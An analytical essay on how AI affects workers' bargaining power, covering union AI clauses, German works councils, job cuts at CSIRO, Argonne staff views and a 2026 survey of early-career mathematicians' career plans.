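Some employers ask staff to help build AI that could do their work. Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026) reports that when Meta introduced its tracking programme, a company memo told employees they could help its AI models "simply by doing their daily work". In *Chinese Workers Horrified as Bosses Direct Them to Train Their AI Replacements*, Tangermann reports that workers in China say their managers have told them to document their work in detail for AI agents. These reports show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

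De Stefano (2026), in *Training Your Replacement, One Keystroke at a Time*, describes this as a hidden form of wage theft and compares it with outsourcing, in which companies have long made staff train their replacements. The bargaining model helps explain the complaint. If documenting her work raises the employer's fallback from 0 to 20, the worker's wage falls by 10 in every later pay period. An employer that pays only her normal wage for the documentation gets a lasting advantage at no extra cost.

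She could refuse or ask for compensation, but this rarely helps if she acts alone. If ten people do the same job, the employer may need only one of them to explain it. Each can then expect the others to give in, and might as well accept a small bonus. Together they could ask for much more, which makes this a natural subject for a union contract.

Some workers resist more quietly. Fast Company reports that more than a third of workers say they hoard expertise because they fear the AI agents they are training will replace them. Withholding expertise is harder than claiming to, especially when software records the work automatically. It may also hurt colleagues who need that expertise.

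### What union contracts contain

Fear of automation can also lead workers to organise. Golin and Rauh found in *The Impact of Fear of Automation* that American workers who were more afraid of losing their job to robots or AI were also more likely to intend to join a union. They may not go on to join, but their intention shows that a threat doesn't always make people settle for less.

A union can raise workers' share of the surplus or limit when the employer may use AI against them. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, surveyed 1,634 American union members in January and February 2025. Of these, 38% said their contract had at least one clause on electronic monitoring or automated management, and 42% didn't know. Even if everyone who gave a definite answer was right, the share with such a clause could be anywhere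 from 38% to 80%.

The most common clause, reported by 23%, requires the employer to notify workers before it introduces a monitoring tool. Notice gives the union time to object, but it doesn't stop the employer from introducing the tool. Between 12% and 18% reported each of the other five kinds of clause, such as a limit on what data the employer may collect or a right to dispute decisions based on the data. Only about 18% of members reported three or more of the six.

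Tables published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth show large differences between unions. Among members of the SEIU, which represents service workers, 55% reported a clause, compared with 17% of members of AFSCME, a union of public employees. Clauses were also about seven percentage points more common where the union had prepared to strike or had invited members to bargaining sessions. More determined unions may be more likely both to use these tactics and to win clauses, so the survey doesn't show that either tactic works.

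Many of the clauses are probably not a response to generative AI, since 51% of members with a contract from 2021 or earlier reported one, compared with 36% of members with a contract from 2024 or 2025. Having a union doesn't guarantee much influence. Across the whole survey, 38% of members agreed that they had meaningful input into how their employer used technology in their job, while 34% disagreed.

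Newer agreements deal with AI more directly. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) describes a contract at ZeniMax, a Microsoft-owned video game company, that requires AI to support workers rather than replace them. Management must also notify the union and negotiate before introducing new AI tools. At the news organisation Politico, unionised reporters took management to arbitration for introducing inaccurate AI tools without the union's permission, and management dismantled the tools.

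The wording of such clauses affects how easily they can be enforced. People's World reports in *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* that in 2026, film and television studios promised the actors' union SAG-AFTRA that they would create characters with AI only where these "bring unique value to a production". A studio could argue that almost any character meets that standard. A duty to negotiate before using a tool is easier to enforce, because an arbitrator only has to check whether the negotiation took place.

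Most American workers can't rely on clauses like these. Unions represented 11.2% of them in 2025, but only 4.4% in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance, where exposure to AI is high. Surveillance may also make it harder to organise the rest. Hertel-Fernandez cites surveys in which union organisers reported that employers used monitoring or automated tools to discourage organising in 14% of union elections in 1999–2003 and 32% in 2016–2021. Organisers may have become better at noticing the tools, which would account for some of the increase. The American privacy group EPIC (2026) expects AI to make such anti-union tactics cheaper and more effective.

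### Consultation and legal rights

German law gives workers a say without requiring a union contract. Workers in any workplace with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council to represent them. The employer must consult the council about new technology and needs its agreement on matters such as workplace monitoring. The council can also veto dismissals, and only a labour court can overrule it. Councils can't bargain over wages directly, but they can influence which pay grade a worker is in.

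These rights appear to protect workers when employers automate. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, followed German workers whose plants adopted robots between 2015 and 2018. Automation made blue-collar workers about four percentage points more likely to keep their jobs at plants with a works council, but no more likely to keep them at plants without one. Councils also raised the pay of older workers and those in routine manual jobs by around 3.5%, mostly by preventing wage cuts.

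The protection from works councils mattered only where employers could easily find new staff. Where labour was scarce, plants kept their workers with or without a council. This fits the bargaining model, since an employer with no good alternative to its current workers has little to threaten them with. Works councils are much more common in large plants, though, so some of the apparent protection may come from other differences between the plants.

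Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, tested consultation in a laboratory experiment for the OECD. Workers from three German manufacturers took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system, and the researchers varied its design to see how this affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design that they believed would preserve the productivity gains and improve the jobs. Agreement is therefore possible, at least in companies used to negotiating with a works council, but the agreed system might not perform as well in a real factory. Milanez recommends studies with more participants, industries and countries.

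In Britain, the TUC wants to use public money to give workers a say. Its 2025 strategy would require public bodies to include union access and recognition in supplier contracts. Public bodies would also have to involve workers in choosing and designing their own technology, and research funders would have to consult unions about technology that affects jobs. The government spends £14 billion a year on private technology suppliers, so the contract rules could reach many companies, though they wouldn't help employees of firms that don't sell to the state.

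The TUC cites the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 as a model. The act created a technology directorate at the National Science Foundation, a government research funder, and requires it to include labour organisations in its work. Such a law could influence which tools researchers develop, but it does not give workers the right to refuse them.

### Cost and delay

Employers can object that consultation is slow. If a tool would save a company £2 million a year, six weeks of negotiation costs it about £230,000 in lost savings, and a competitor without a union can start using the tool immediately. AI tools also change every few months, so a duty to negotiate over each new version could leave the company permanently behind. If it then loses customers, its workers may end up worse off than if they had accepted the tool.

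A delay can also save money. The TUC describes how, in 2016, Britain's Legal Aid Agency introduced a system to assess lawyers' fee claims automatically and did not consult the staff who handled them. The system got 19% of claims wrong, compared with 3% for the staff, and the agency had to pay for audits and corrections. A union representative helped identify the problem. The TUC chose this example to support its case, and consultation won't always catch such errors. But the people who do a job are likely to know which cases the software will get wrong.

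Findeisen and colleagues found no sign that works councils held back robot adoption. Plants with councils bought higher-quality robots, gave staff more training and had faster productivity growth afterwards. During adoption, the gap between plants with and without councils in the share of workers receiving training grew from about 5 percentage points to about 15. Workers may be more willing to learn the new system if they expect to keep their jobs. But a factory installs a robot once and uses it for years, so consultation may be a greater burden for software that changes constantly.

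Another objection is that protecting current staff may hurt people still looking for a job, because a company that can't easily dismiss people or cut their pay might hire fewer beginners. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that young people's employment in exposed jobs had declined more, relative to other jobs, where union density was above the median. This doesn't show that bargaining caused the larger decline, because heavily unionised parts of the economy differ in many other ways. But unions that negotiate only over dismissals would leave this risk in place, and could reduce it by also asking for a minimum number of trainee posts.

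Contracts can also limit the delay. A company and a union could agree on rules for each use of AI instead of each product. The company would only have to give notice of a tool that drafts emails, but it would have to negotiate over one that rates staff or assigns their work. They would reopen talks after an update only if it added a new use. With a 30-day limit on negotiations, the £2 million tool would cost the company at most about £165,000 in lost savings, and the company could spend that month testing the tool in one department.

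## Scientists in public laboratories and government

A public laboratory can negotiate over a new AI tool without losing customers to a rival, and it has no shareholders who might welcome job cuts. But politicians set its budget, which doesn't automatically grow when AI lets the laboratory do more research. The effect on staff depends on who benefits from the time saved. If AI saves a tenth of everyone's time in a laboratory of 200 people, the director could keep all 200 and do more research, or a finance ministry could cut 20 posts and expect the remaining 180 people to do the work of 200.

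Government scientists also have few other employers to turn to. *Challenges*, a chapter from the Australian Parliament's inquiry into the national science agency, includes evidence from Edward Doddridge that job cuts there increase competition for posts at universities and elsewhere. Specialists who lose their jobs in such cuts have to look for work at the same time as many colleagues with similar skills.

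Many of these scientists handle classified or unpublished data that they can't paste into a public chatbot. This slows the spread of AI, but an employer can still run its own system. The public relies on these scientists' work, such as flood forecasts and safety tests, so an AI error can hurt people. When government scientists object to AI, they may be defending the quality of their work as well as their jobs, and the two motives are hard to tell apart.

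### The Argonne study

The most detailed study of these scientists' views comes from Argonne National Laboratory, a US government-funded laboratory with several thousand staff. In January 2024 it released Argo, an internal chatbot that ran on a private copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and didn't store conversations. For *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization*, Wagman, Dearing and Chetty (2025) surveyed staff from April to June, keeping 66 of the 80 responses, and interviewed 22 staff between April and July. Half of those interviewed worked in science divisions and half in operations, which includes IT, safety and communications.

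Staff were still experimenting with language models. Fewer than 10% used Argo in any given month, though some also used ChatGPT and other commercial tools. In the survey, 29% agreed that language models had become essential to their work. Staff mostly used the models for emails, reports and code.

Only three of the 66 respondents (5%) mentioned AI's effect on jobs. Far more worried that the models were unreliable (44%) or that people would rely on them too much (21%). But the 5% isn't comparable with the shares of worried workers in national polls, because respondents were asked to describe any "ethical concerns" about using language models at work, not whether they feared for their jobs. Plenty of people who fear losing their job wouldn't think of that as an ethical concern. In the half-hour interviews, many people raised the subject.

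Most scientists and other technical staff felt their jobs were safe. One scientist manager compared AI to finite element analysis, a method of simulating physical structures that replaced slow calculations by hand. A safety manager expected AI to free up time for work that otherwise wouldn't get done. A scientist said much of his job was making sure a laser hit the right spot, which he thought AI wouldn't do well for a very long time. Only one technical interviewee, a data scientist, expected AI to take his job, and he looked forward to having a fully automated workflow that "kind of replaces me".

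Interviewees were more worried about colleagues in IT and communications. An IT worker who updated databases and fixed problems with applications thought AI would put people out of work fairly soon, especially older people who didn't want to learn new technology. A survey respondent in communications had found an AI-generated publication that she felt plagiarised her ideas. She also thought researchers had less respect for her work now that a chatbot could write, and she warned that research writing would be next.

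Managers mostly expected to hire people with different skills rather than fewer people. One said his group might need "a few less" of the scientists who run instruments and interpret the data, and more people who could adapt language models. An operations manager who used to look for good writers now wanted people who could hold a conversation on the phone.

These views come from a small and unusual group. Wagman and colleagues recruited people through mailing lists and at presentations that their collaborators gave at the laboratory, and they acknowledge that participants tended to be early adopters. Only six interviewees were listed as managers. One of the three researchers worked at Argonne, and an employee might hesitate to admit to a colleague that software could do their job. The study is good evidence of how some staff reasoned in 2024, but not of how common their views were.

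### Which reasons for confidence still hold

The weakest reason in 2026 is that AI makes too many mistakes for serious science. Those mistakes reflected the tools of the time, and GPT-3.5 was already behind the best models when the interviews took place. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) notes that by September 2026 AI had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Scientists who work mostly in text, code or equations can no longer assume that AI can only edit their work.

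Physical work, such as aiming a laser, is better protected from AI, but it is only part of most scientists' jobs, and a climate modeller who works entirely at a desk does none of it. Argonne staff were already using language models for the work surrounding experiments. A safety expert with no training in software engineering took a couple of days to build an application that controlled old instrument-checking programs. A data scientist there was automating the analysis of X-ray images, which normally needs an expert to tune more than 20 settings. If AI takes over the analysis, a laboratory still needs someone at the instrument, but one person might be able to look after more experiments.

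Accountability may protect some jobs however good the models get. A scientist at Argonne pointed out that if he publishes something wrong, there is a person to discuss it with. Governments also need someone accountable when they ban a pesticide or approve a dam. But one person can be accountable for work that used to take five. Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026), in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that replacement is already happening in a different form, as researchers go from creating work to curating what AI produces. Researchers would then remain responsible for results they no longer fully understand. The paper argues for this claim but does not measure it, and a count of scientists would not detect such a loss.

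Of the reasons to expect steady staff numbers, the endless supply of research questions is the most durable because it doesn't depend on AI's limitations. A laboratory with more questions than staff can use any amount of extra capacity. But it still needs money for salaries, and none of the Argonne managers who expected steady numbers controlled how much Congress gave the laboratory.

The scientist with the laser meant to be reassuring when he said that AI programming help was like "having a free junior scientist" whom his group couldn't have afforded anyway. Nobody lost a job to it in 2024, but if the group later gets the money for a junior post, it will have less reason to create one.

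The assumption that AI helps office staff more than scientists may also be out of date. In the German research organisation Fraunhofer, Schmidt, Petzolt and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, surveyed staff who had access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, on a scale from −3 to +3:

| Average rating of Copilot's usefulness | November–December 2024 | March–April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
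| Scientific staff | 0.42 | 1.09 |
| Administrative staff | 0.94 | 1.35 |

The gap halved in a few months. This could be due to chance, since only 106 people answered the first time and 90, mostly different people, the second. Scientists who found Copilot useless may also have stopped answering. Still, the gap moved in the opposite direction from what we would expect if scientific work were beyond AI's abilities.

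### What Canadian federal unions ask for

Canada's federal unions have made the most specific demands on behalf of government scientists and their colleagues. The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC) represents more than 80,000 public-sector professionals, including federal scientists. PIPSC's *Artificial Intelligence* calls for contract clauses that guarantee protection from AI surveillance, advance notice of changes, funding for retraining and a process for negotiating over AI. It also proposes a permanent committee of unions and government to oversee AI in the public sector.

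The Public Service Alliance of Canada (PSAC), which represents a broader range of federal workers, already has a notice clause. According to PSAC, management must give at least 180 days' written notice of technological change and consult the union before making changes that affect people's jobs. In 2026 it was negotiating for more:

- a commitment to use technology to augment employees' work, not replace it
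- a ban on automated systems that make or support decisions on hiring, discipline or conditions of employment
- limits on electronic surveillance to monitor performance
- mandatory training for everyone
- protection from personal liability for an AI tool's errors

The last demand is in tension with the idea that accountability will protect jobs. If no employee is liable for an AI tool's mistakes, an employer has one less reason to keep an expert to check it. But the alternative is worse for the expert, who could take the blame for a system that management chose and that they had too little time to check.

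Government scientists have a particular reason to object to surveillance software that records their drafts and messages. In PIPSC's 2024 survey of federal scientists, 13% reported that a manager or supervisor had asked them to alter or leave out findings for non-scientific reasons. The software's records could expose a scientist who wants to resist such a request or ask a colleague for advice about it.

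On June 4, 2026, the federal government announced a national AI strategy that it described as "pro-worker", with over $2 billion in funding. It had earlier promised to use AI to make itself more efficient, and to cap the size of the public service rather than cut it. The Treasury Board, the employer in many federal negotiations, has had its own AI strategy for the public service since March 2025.

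Both unions rejected the national strategy within days. In *“AI for all” holds little for public sector workers* (2026), PIPSC complained that the strategy contained no estimate of how many federal jobs AI would affect, no guarantee of retraining and no commitment to consult unions before introducing AI in federal workplaces. PSAC wanted guarantees that AI wouldn't replace workers, and said some employees had asked for AI training and been refused.

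A national strategy covers the whole economy, so the government could reasonably leave its own staffing to the Treasury Board and collective bargaining. But PIPSC says the Treasury Board's strategy doesn't guarantee job protection either. That leaves bargaining, where the government has reason to promise little. A job guarantee would be expensive if AI saved a lot of labour, and taxpayers could fairly ask why they should pay employees who have no work to do.

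The unions fear more deeply that the government will use AI as cover for cuts it wants to make anyway. A promise that AI will augment staff and not replace them would give little protection against that. A department could cut 50 posts to meet a savings target, wait six months and then buy software to help the remaining staff cope. On paper, it would not have replaced anyone with AI. A notice clause that applies only to new technology would not cover the job cuts either.

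### Few surveys of government scientists

Union demands aren't a measure of what members think, because PIPSC and PSAC have to prepare for risks that may never materialise and ask for more than they expect to get. PSAC cites a poll in which 56% of people didn't trust AI with their sensitive data, but that poll was of the public, about tax and pension records, and doesn't show what federal workers expect to happen to their jobs.

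I have found no representative survey in any country that asked government scientists how likely they were to lose their job to AI. A department or union may have an unpublished one. Newer research is mostly about how scientists use the tools. Schmidt and colleagues asked about usefulness and reliability, but say their sample is too small to represent Fraunhofer's 32,000 employees. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) is based on interviews with 12 scientists in laboratories and the field, at universities and in industry, about how they use AI and what stops them.

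PIPSC's surveys come closest in scale. It has questioned federal scientists four times since 2013, with thousands of responses in total. The results in PIPSC's *A science roadmap for Canada’s future* are mainly about money, staffing and political interference:

| Federal scientists who | 2013 | 2017 | 2021 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| would "definitely" recommend the career to young scientists | 10% | 21% | 38% | 26% |

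In 2024, 52% reported cuts to their own programme's funding, up from 25% in 2021. Morale rose and fell with government policy well before generative AI, so low morale among scientists in 2026 doesn't necessarily reflect concern about AI. PIPSC could measure that concern by adding one question to its next survey, such as the one Hartley and colleagues used about the chance of losing your job to generative AI within two years. Unhappy members might still be more likely to reply, but PIPSC could compare answers across fields, and between scientists who work at a desk and those who work with instruments.

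### The job cuts at CSIRO

Australia's national science agency, the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), shows how hard it can be to tell what caused a job loss. Its staff union counted 818 announced job losses between mid-2024 and November 2025, including more than 400 science support roles and 120 jobs at Data61, its AI and data research unit. On November 18, 2025, CSIRO (2025) announced it would cut another 300 to 350 research roles. By July 2026 the total had passed 1,100, and staff had heard that merging Data61 with the manufacturing unit could put up to 140 more jobs at risk.

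CSIRO's management attributes the cuts to funding that hasn't kept up with costs, and mentions AI only as work it wants to expand. The November announcement listed AI among the technologies CSIRO wanted to apply in Australian industries, and in July 2026 the chief executive, Doug Hilton, said the merger would help the agency make the best use of its AI skills. The union, the CSIRO Staff Association, blames the government and management, and didn't name AI as a cause in its accounts of the merger and the threat of further cuts. The parliamentary inquiry's chapter on CSIRO's problems doesn't name AI as a cause either.

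Management and the union agree about funding, but both want more of it from the government, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. CSIRO's accounts are more convincing. Spending on labour rose by 24% in five years. Main government funding was growing by only about 1.3% a year, according to Hilton in the Scone Advocate's *CSIRO's massive job cuts hit environmental research*. Of CSIRO's more than 840 buildings, 83% are past the end of their technical life, and the agency says it needs $80 million to $135 million a year for a decade to repair and replace infrastructure and technology. Chatbots also played no part in an earlier decline in staffing, from 4,510 full-time equivalent positions in 2009–10 to 3,693 in 2021–22, which a pandemic-era jobs measure then temporarily reversed.

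From the dates and job titles alone, someone could easily conclude that AI caused the job losses at CSIRO. The agency tested Microsoft's Copilot from January to June 2024. *Survey Insights on M365 Copilot Adoption* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2024) found that staff thought it helped with meeting summaries and emails. The union's count of job losses starts just after the trial, and over the next year and a half CSIRO cut hundreds of support roles, including 76 jobs in an IT service team. Argonne's scientists expected AI to take these kinds of jobs. A study that compared occupations more and less exposed to AI might well have counted the cuts as an effect of AI.

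The trial makes that unlikely. CSIRO had only 300 Copilot licences for the whole agency, spread across many kinds of job, and the results were mixed. Data61's leaders had warned staff of a funding shortfall in March 2024, halfway through the trial. Support staff are an obvious target for cuts when money is short, regardless of what software can do, and CSIRO told the inquiry that it had looked for savings outside research first.

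The union told the inquiry that after support staff left, the remaining staff had heavier workloads, researchers did more administration, and there were long waits for equipment repairs. The union has an interest in reporting such problems, but they are what we would expect if the agency had cut the posts without AI taking over the work.

The losses at Data61 are harder to interpret. CSIRO Staff Association's *CSIRO pulls the plug on Data61 with manufacturing amalgamation* (2026) breaks them down:

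| How people left Data61 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Resigned | 59 |
| Fixed-term contract ended | 42 |
| Casual staff let go | 10 |
| Retired | 7 |

A count of redundancies would have missed almost all of these losses. Early-career roles were the largest group, with 28 of the losses. Researchers elsewhere have attributed a similar pattern to AI, but the simpler reason here is that an agency short of money can shrink without paying redundancy by letting contracts run out, and early-career researchers are often on fixed-term contracts.

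AI may also have contributed to the resignations by improving some employees' prospects elsewhere. Data61's staff had skills that technology companies were paying well for, and CSIRO acknowledges that its senior researchers earn less than their counterparts in universities and industry. The published figures don't include the reasons the 59 left.

Budget cuts can also hide an effect of AI. Suppose an agency has to cut 100 posts and would normally take 50 from support and 50 from research. If AI can do some of the paperwork, the agency might take 70 from support and 30 from research. Because of AI, 20 more support workers and 20 fewer researchers would lose their jobs. The total would still be 100, and management could truthfully say that the budget was the reason for every cut.

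Spending on AI can also use up money that would have paid salaries. CSIRO's information technology costs rose by 35% in five years because of software licences, data storage and cybersecurity. The inquiry's chapter doesn't give a separate figure for AI, so AI's share is unknown.

In the private sector, the dispute can run the other way. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) reports that a union accused Qantas of using AI "to launder" job cuts after the airline announced in 2026 that it would cut 850 jobs as part of an AI-driven overhaul and move some corporate work overseas. An airline can impress investors by talking about AI, while a science agency that wants more public money has more to gain from talking about its budget shortfall.

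I think funding explains nearly all of CSIRO's cuts up to the end of 2025. I am less confident that it will explain future cuts, because AI can do far more than it could during the Copilot trial, and managers choosing between posts will know that. Extra government funding won't show whether AI contributed either. CSIRO received $620 million more over two budget rounds, but most of it was for infrastructure, so support jobs might not come back even if AI had nothing to do with their loss. CSIRO could make the next round of cuts easier to judge by recording what work each lost post involved and checking a year later whether that work is being done by a colleague, a contractor, software or nobody.

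## Early-career researchers and the academic job market

Like CSIRO, universities can lose early-career researchers by letting their contracts run out. Doctoral students and postdocs (researchers who have a doctorate but only a temporary job) need somebody to offer them their next contract. AI could therefore end their academic careers without doing their current jobs, and it could end some of those careers even if universities kept every post they have now.

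### How papers lead to a permanent job

In the US, mathematicians who want an academic career usually spend a few years as postdocs and then compete for tenure-track posts, which become permanent if the university approves of their work over the first several years. One postdoc position in the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Job Openings* starts in August 2027, lasts three years, includes teaching two courses a year and doesn't lead to tenure. Permanent posts are scarcer. In early September 2026, the nine newest vacancies in the European Mathematical Society's *Jobs* were seven for postdocs, one for a doctoral student and one for a lecturer. The list exaggerates the imbalance because postdocs leave every few years, so their posts are advertised more often than professors'.

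Hiring committees judge applicants partly by their publications. A scoring guide for faculty searches at Michigan State University rewards many papers per year, frequent citations, publication in high-impact journals and intellectually deep work.

Counting papers was a reasonable shortcut for judging researchers when few people could write a good paper without understanding the subject. Pal and Park (2026), in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, argue that AI has weakened the link between good papers and understanding, above all in mathematics and the theoretical sciences, because people can now produce impressive results without the understanding they once needed. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an extreme case, in which a publisher removed 200 papers that a University of Chicago statistician had written in under a year.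 The statistician acknowledged using AI and defended the quality of the work.

AI changes the competition even if the number of posts stays the same. Suppose 100 people with four papers each compete for five posts. If the best AI lets its users write eight papers each, the average chance of getting a post is still 5%, but anyone who refuses to use AI, or can't afford the best version, has half as many papers as those who use it.

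### What young mathematicians answered

Three doctoral students at MIT, Anna Brandenberger, Hanna Mularczyk and Dora Woodruff, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*. Their online form was open from September 17 to October 8, 2026. They asked colleagues at other universities to send it to their departments, often through mailing lists, and it also spread by word of mouth and in conference group chats. About 85% of the respondents were graduate students, and most worked in the US and in pure mathematics.

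The result that struck the researchers most came from a question about whether "the probability of you continuing in academic math" had "increased or decreased over the last couple of months". It had decreased for 69.9%. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* give figures from the survey's other charts:

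| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer | People who answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 69.9% lower | about 9% higher | 266 |
| Effect of AI on getting a tenure-track job | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier | 262 |
| Effect of AI on motivation for research | 77% less motivated | 10% more motivated | 263 |
| Using AI for research | 54.8% dislike it | 31% like it | 230 |

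Many of them pay for an AI tool they don't enjoy. Of the 181 who said how they paid for an AI subscription, 62% paid for it themselves, 23% had access through their university, and 20% had access through their adviser or research group (some gave more than one answer). DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese article on the survey, reports that about 17% of all respondents spent \$200 a month on the top ChatGPT plan. Over a year, that would take 6% of a \$40,000 salary before tax.

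Competition explains some of this. One respondent "would strongly prefer to never use AI in math" but felt pressure to keep up with colleagues, and would gladly follow a common rule if the field agreed on one. Others were happy with the tools. One reported much higher productivity, and another got more done but had become "much more pessimistic about the future". AI users in other jobs show a similar pattern.

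Respondents also described losing results to people who used AI. One research group showed a visiting graduate student unfinished work it had decided to do mostly without AI. The visitor later sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof that solved one of the problems. Another respondent no longer thought it possible to publish a partial result, since somebody might quickly publish the full solution. Some people have therefore stopped talking about their current work or listing open questions at the end of their papers. Losing a result hurts junior researchers more than professors, who still have their jobs afterwards.

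Mentoring may suffer too. Several professors sent one respondent AI-generated proofs to check, which felt to them like a demotion "from collaborator to machine checker". Another respondent's first paper came from a simple but tedious calculation that an older student needed. AI could easily do that calculation now, but doing it also gained the respondent a mentor who helped throughout their doctorate.

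### Whether they will leave

*The AI dissenter viewpoint*, by tasmin, lists the concern that early-career mathematicians will "leave en masse in the next 5 years". The 70% figure is consistent with this but doesn't show how many would leave, because the question asked only whether people's chances of staying had gone up or down. Someone who went from 95% to 90% counts the same as someone who went from 80% to 20%. If 70% of a group of 1,000 each became five percentage points less likely to stay, about 35 more people would leave. If they each became 40 points less likely to stay, about 280 more would leave.

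Respondents' plans had changed much less than their expectations. According to Radar Digital, 81% had considered changing their career or academic plans because of AI, but only 8%, about 20 people, had decided to. Another 56% were undecided. One respondent expected AI to force them out of mathematics eventually, but wrote, "My plan is to ignore this and proceed with math for now". Undecided people may well leave later, especially if a good job comes up elsewhere.

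The survey was also open to anyone who received the form and wanted to answer. If people whose chances had fallen were three and a half times as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be 40% instead of 70%. Brandenberger and her colleagues call the survey an "informal temperature check" and acknowledge that their own views may have affected the questions and whom they contacted.

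The question about staying in mathematics doesn't mention AI, so money could be another reason for pessimism. The American Economic Association (AEA, 2025) listed cuts to government grants, a higher tax on some university endowments and difficulties with student visas among the shocks to US universities in 2025. The American Political Science Association (APSA, 2026) described further upheaval in the first half of 2026 at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which also funds the Nebraska postdoc. But most of these shocks began well before the "last couple of months" in the question, so they can better explain why young mathematicians' prospects were already poor than why so many became more pessimistic that autumn, when AI companies were announcing one mathematical result after another.

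The answers are already out of date, because nearly all of them came in before October 6, when OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems. In November, as DeepTech describes, a number theorist at Anthropic worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. In *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*, Chu (2026) quotes the mathematician Bryna Kra, who said that month that mathematics had changed more in two months than in the previous century. Young mathematicians are probably more worried now, although some may have begun to adapt.

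### Posts, applications and departures

Nobody seems to have published a count of mathematics posts, applicants or departures for the current hiring season. Departments are still hiring. The National Association of Mathematicians' *job announcements* include two from late October 2026, after OpenAI's release: an assistant professorship at Boston University with an expected salary of \$120,000 to \$140,000, and a tenure-track post in statistics at the University of the Pacific. These announcements can't show whether there are fewer such posts than last year, and a university may have approved a post long before advertising it.

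Counts from other fields show how bad the academic market can get for other reasons:

- In economics, full-time academic posts in the US fell by 33% in 2025, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economics job market update* (2025).
- In linguistics, Deal (2026), in *Job market update, fall 2026*, found that advertisements for professor-track posts between July and mid-November were slightly up on 2025 but still the third lowest on record. Job postings in the field have been falling for ten years.
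- In political science, APSA reported that postings were still declining in the first half of 2026, mostly because of a drop in posts outside the tenure track.

Economics lost a third of these posts before AI could do much original mathematics, and the decline in linguistics started years before ChatGPT's release. A 20% or 30% fall in mathematics posts this year would therefore be weak evidence, on its own, of an effect of AI. The evidence would be stronger if mathematics departments cut posts faster than other departments in the same universities, because those departments share most of their financial problems.

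New PhDs can find work even when the academic market is bad. In a survey published by the University of Arkansas, economics departments reported that 353 of their 394 new PhDs who looked for a job for 2025–26 had found one. Most of these people probably searched before the worst of the 2025 decline, and the total doesn't show how many had wanted to be professors.

Finding out whether mathematicians are leaving by choice would require counting applicants as well as posts. If the number of applicants fell much faster than the number of posts, many would have given up on academia before being rejected. A fall in posts without a fall in applicants would mean that people were being forced out by a lack of jobs. Counting applications wouldn't work as well, since AI makes it easy for each person to send more of them. MathJobs, the website where Boston University advertises its post, probably has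 records that could settle this.

In *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, Hagen (2026) invited mathematicians to describe their views and their position in the profession. Hagen mentioned in a comment that others were planning a more statistical survey with help from social scientists. That survey would be most useful if it drew people at random from departments' lists and contacted them again a year later to see who had left.

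### Is mathematics typical?

The closest comparison is the Harbingers project, which has followed early-career researchers for years. *Do early career researchers consider AI as an opportunity or a threat?* (2026) reports on the project's 2025 interviews with more than 60 researchers across six countries and many subjects. It concludes that AI is a "double-edged sword", with huge potential and significant challenges.

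This sounds milder than the mathematicians' answers, but the interviewers never asked directly about job security. They asked more than 50 other questions and looked at what people volunteered about their careers. Researchers who fear for their jobs might not bring it up, just as few scientists at Argonne mentioned jobs when asked about ethics. The interviews also took place before AI's mathematical breakthroughs of 2026. For its first analysis, the team used Google's AI tool NotebookLM, which it found better at picking out themes than the differences between people that a comparison between fields depends on.

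No other science seems to have a comparable survey from 2026, so it is hard to say how unusual mathematicians are. They have good reason to feel threatened sooner than most, because a mathematical result consists entirely of text and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. AI can therefore get from a question to a reliable answer without a physical experiment, whereas a chemist still has to run the reaction. Theoretical computer science and theoretical physics are more like mathematics, and some theoretical computer scientists are among the 268 respondents.

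Even within mathematics, AI may threaten some researchers' jobs more than others. One applied mathematician was "quite comfortable with betting" that AI wouldn't replace people who can apply ideas across disciplines. Experimental scientists also compete on publications, and AI can speed up their coding, analysis and writing, so paper counts could become a worse guide to ability in biology too, even if AI never does the lab work.

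### Proposals for hiring

One respondent asked, "how will future hiring committees know that I'm smart" if AI can reproduce the respondent's papers? In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that committees spend more time with applicants. Writing from MIT the day before OpenAI's October release, they argue that AI will reorient the profession, not make it obsolete. Mathematicians would care less about who proved a theorem first and more about understanding, judgement and communication. Departments would no longer treat papers alone as decisive and would rely more on talks, discussions, oral examinations, mentoring and collaborative work.

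Pal and Park's model shows how much depends on the quality of the interview. In the model, applicants either study their field deeply, which is hard work, or study it superficially and use AI to write papers. The department sees whether they have many papers and whether they pass an interview. Everyone who understands the field passes, and those who don't understand it fail with probability $\tau$. In one stable outcome, only the most able applicants study deeply, and the department hires those who have many papers and pass. The chance that such a person really understands the field is

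$\dfrac{\pi_H}{\pi_H + (1-\tau)\,\pi_M}$

Here $\pi_H$ is the share of applicants with high potential, who write many papers either way, and $\pi_M$ is the share with medium potential, who need AI to write that many. If these shares are 20% and 40%, and the interview catches half of those who don't understand the field, the chance is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2), or 50%. If it catches 80%, the chance rises to 71%.

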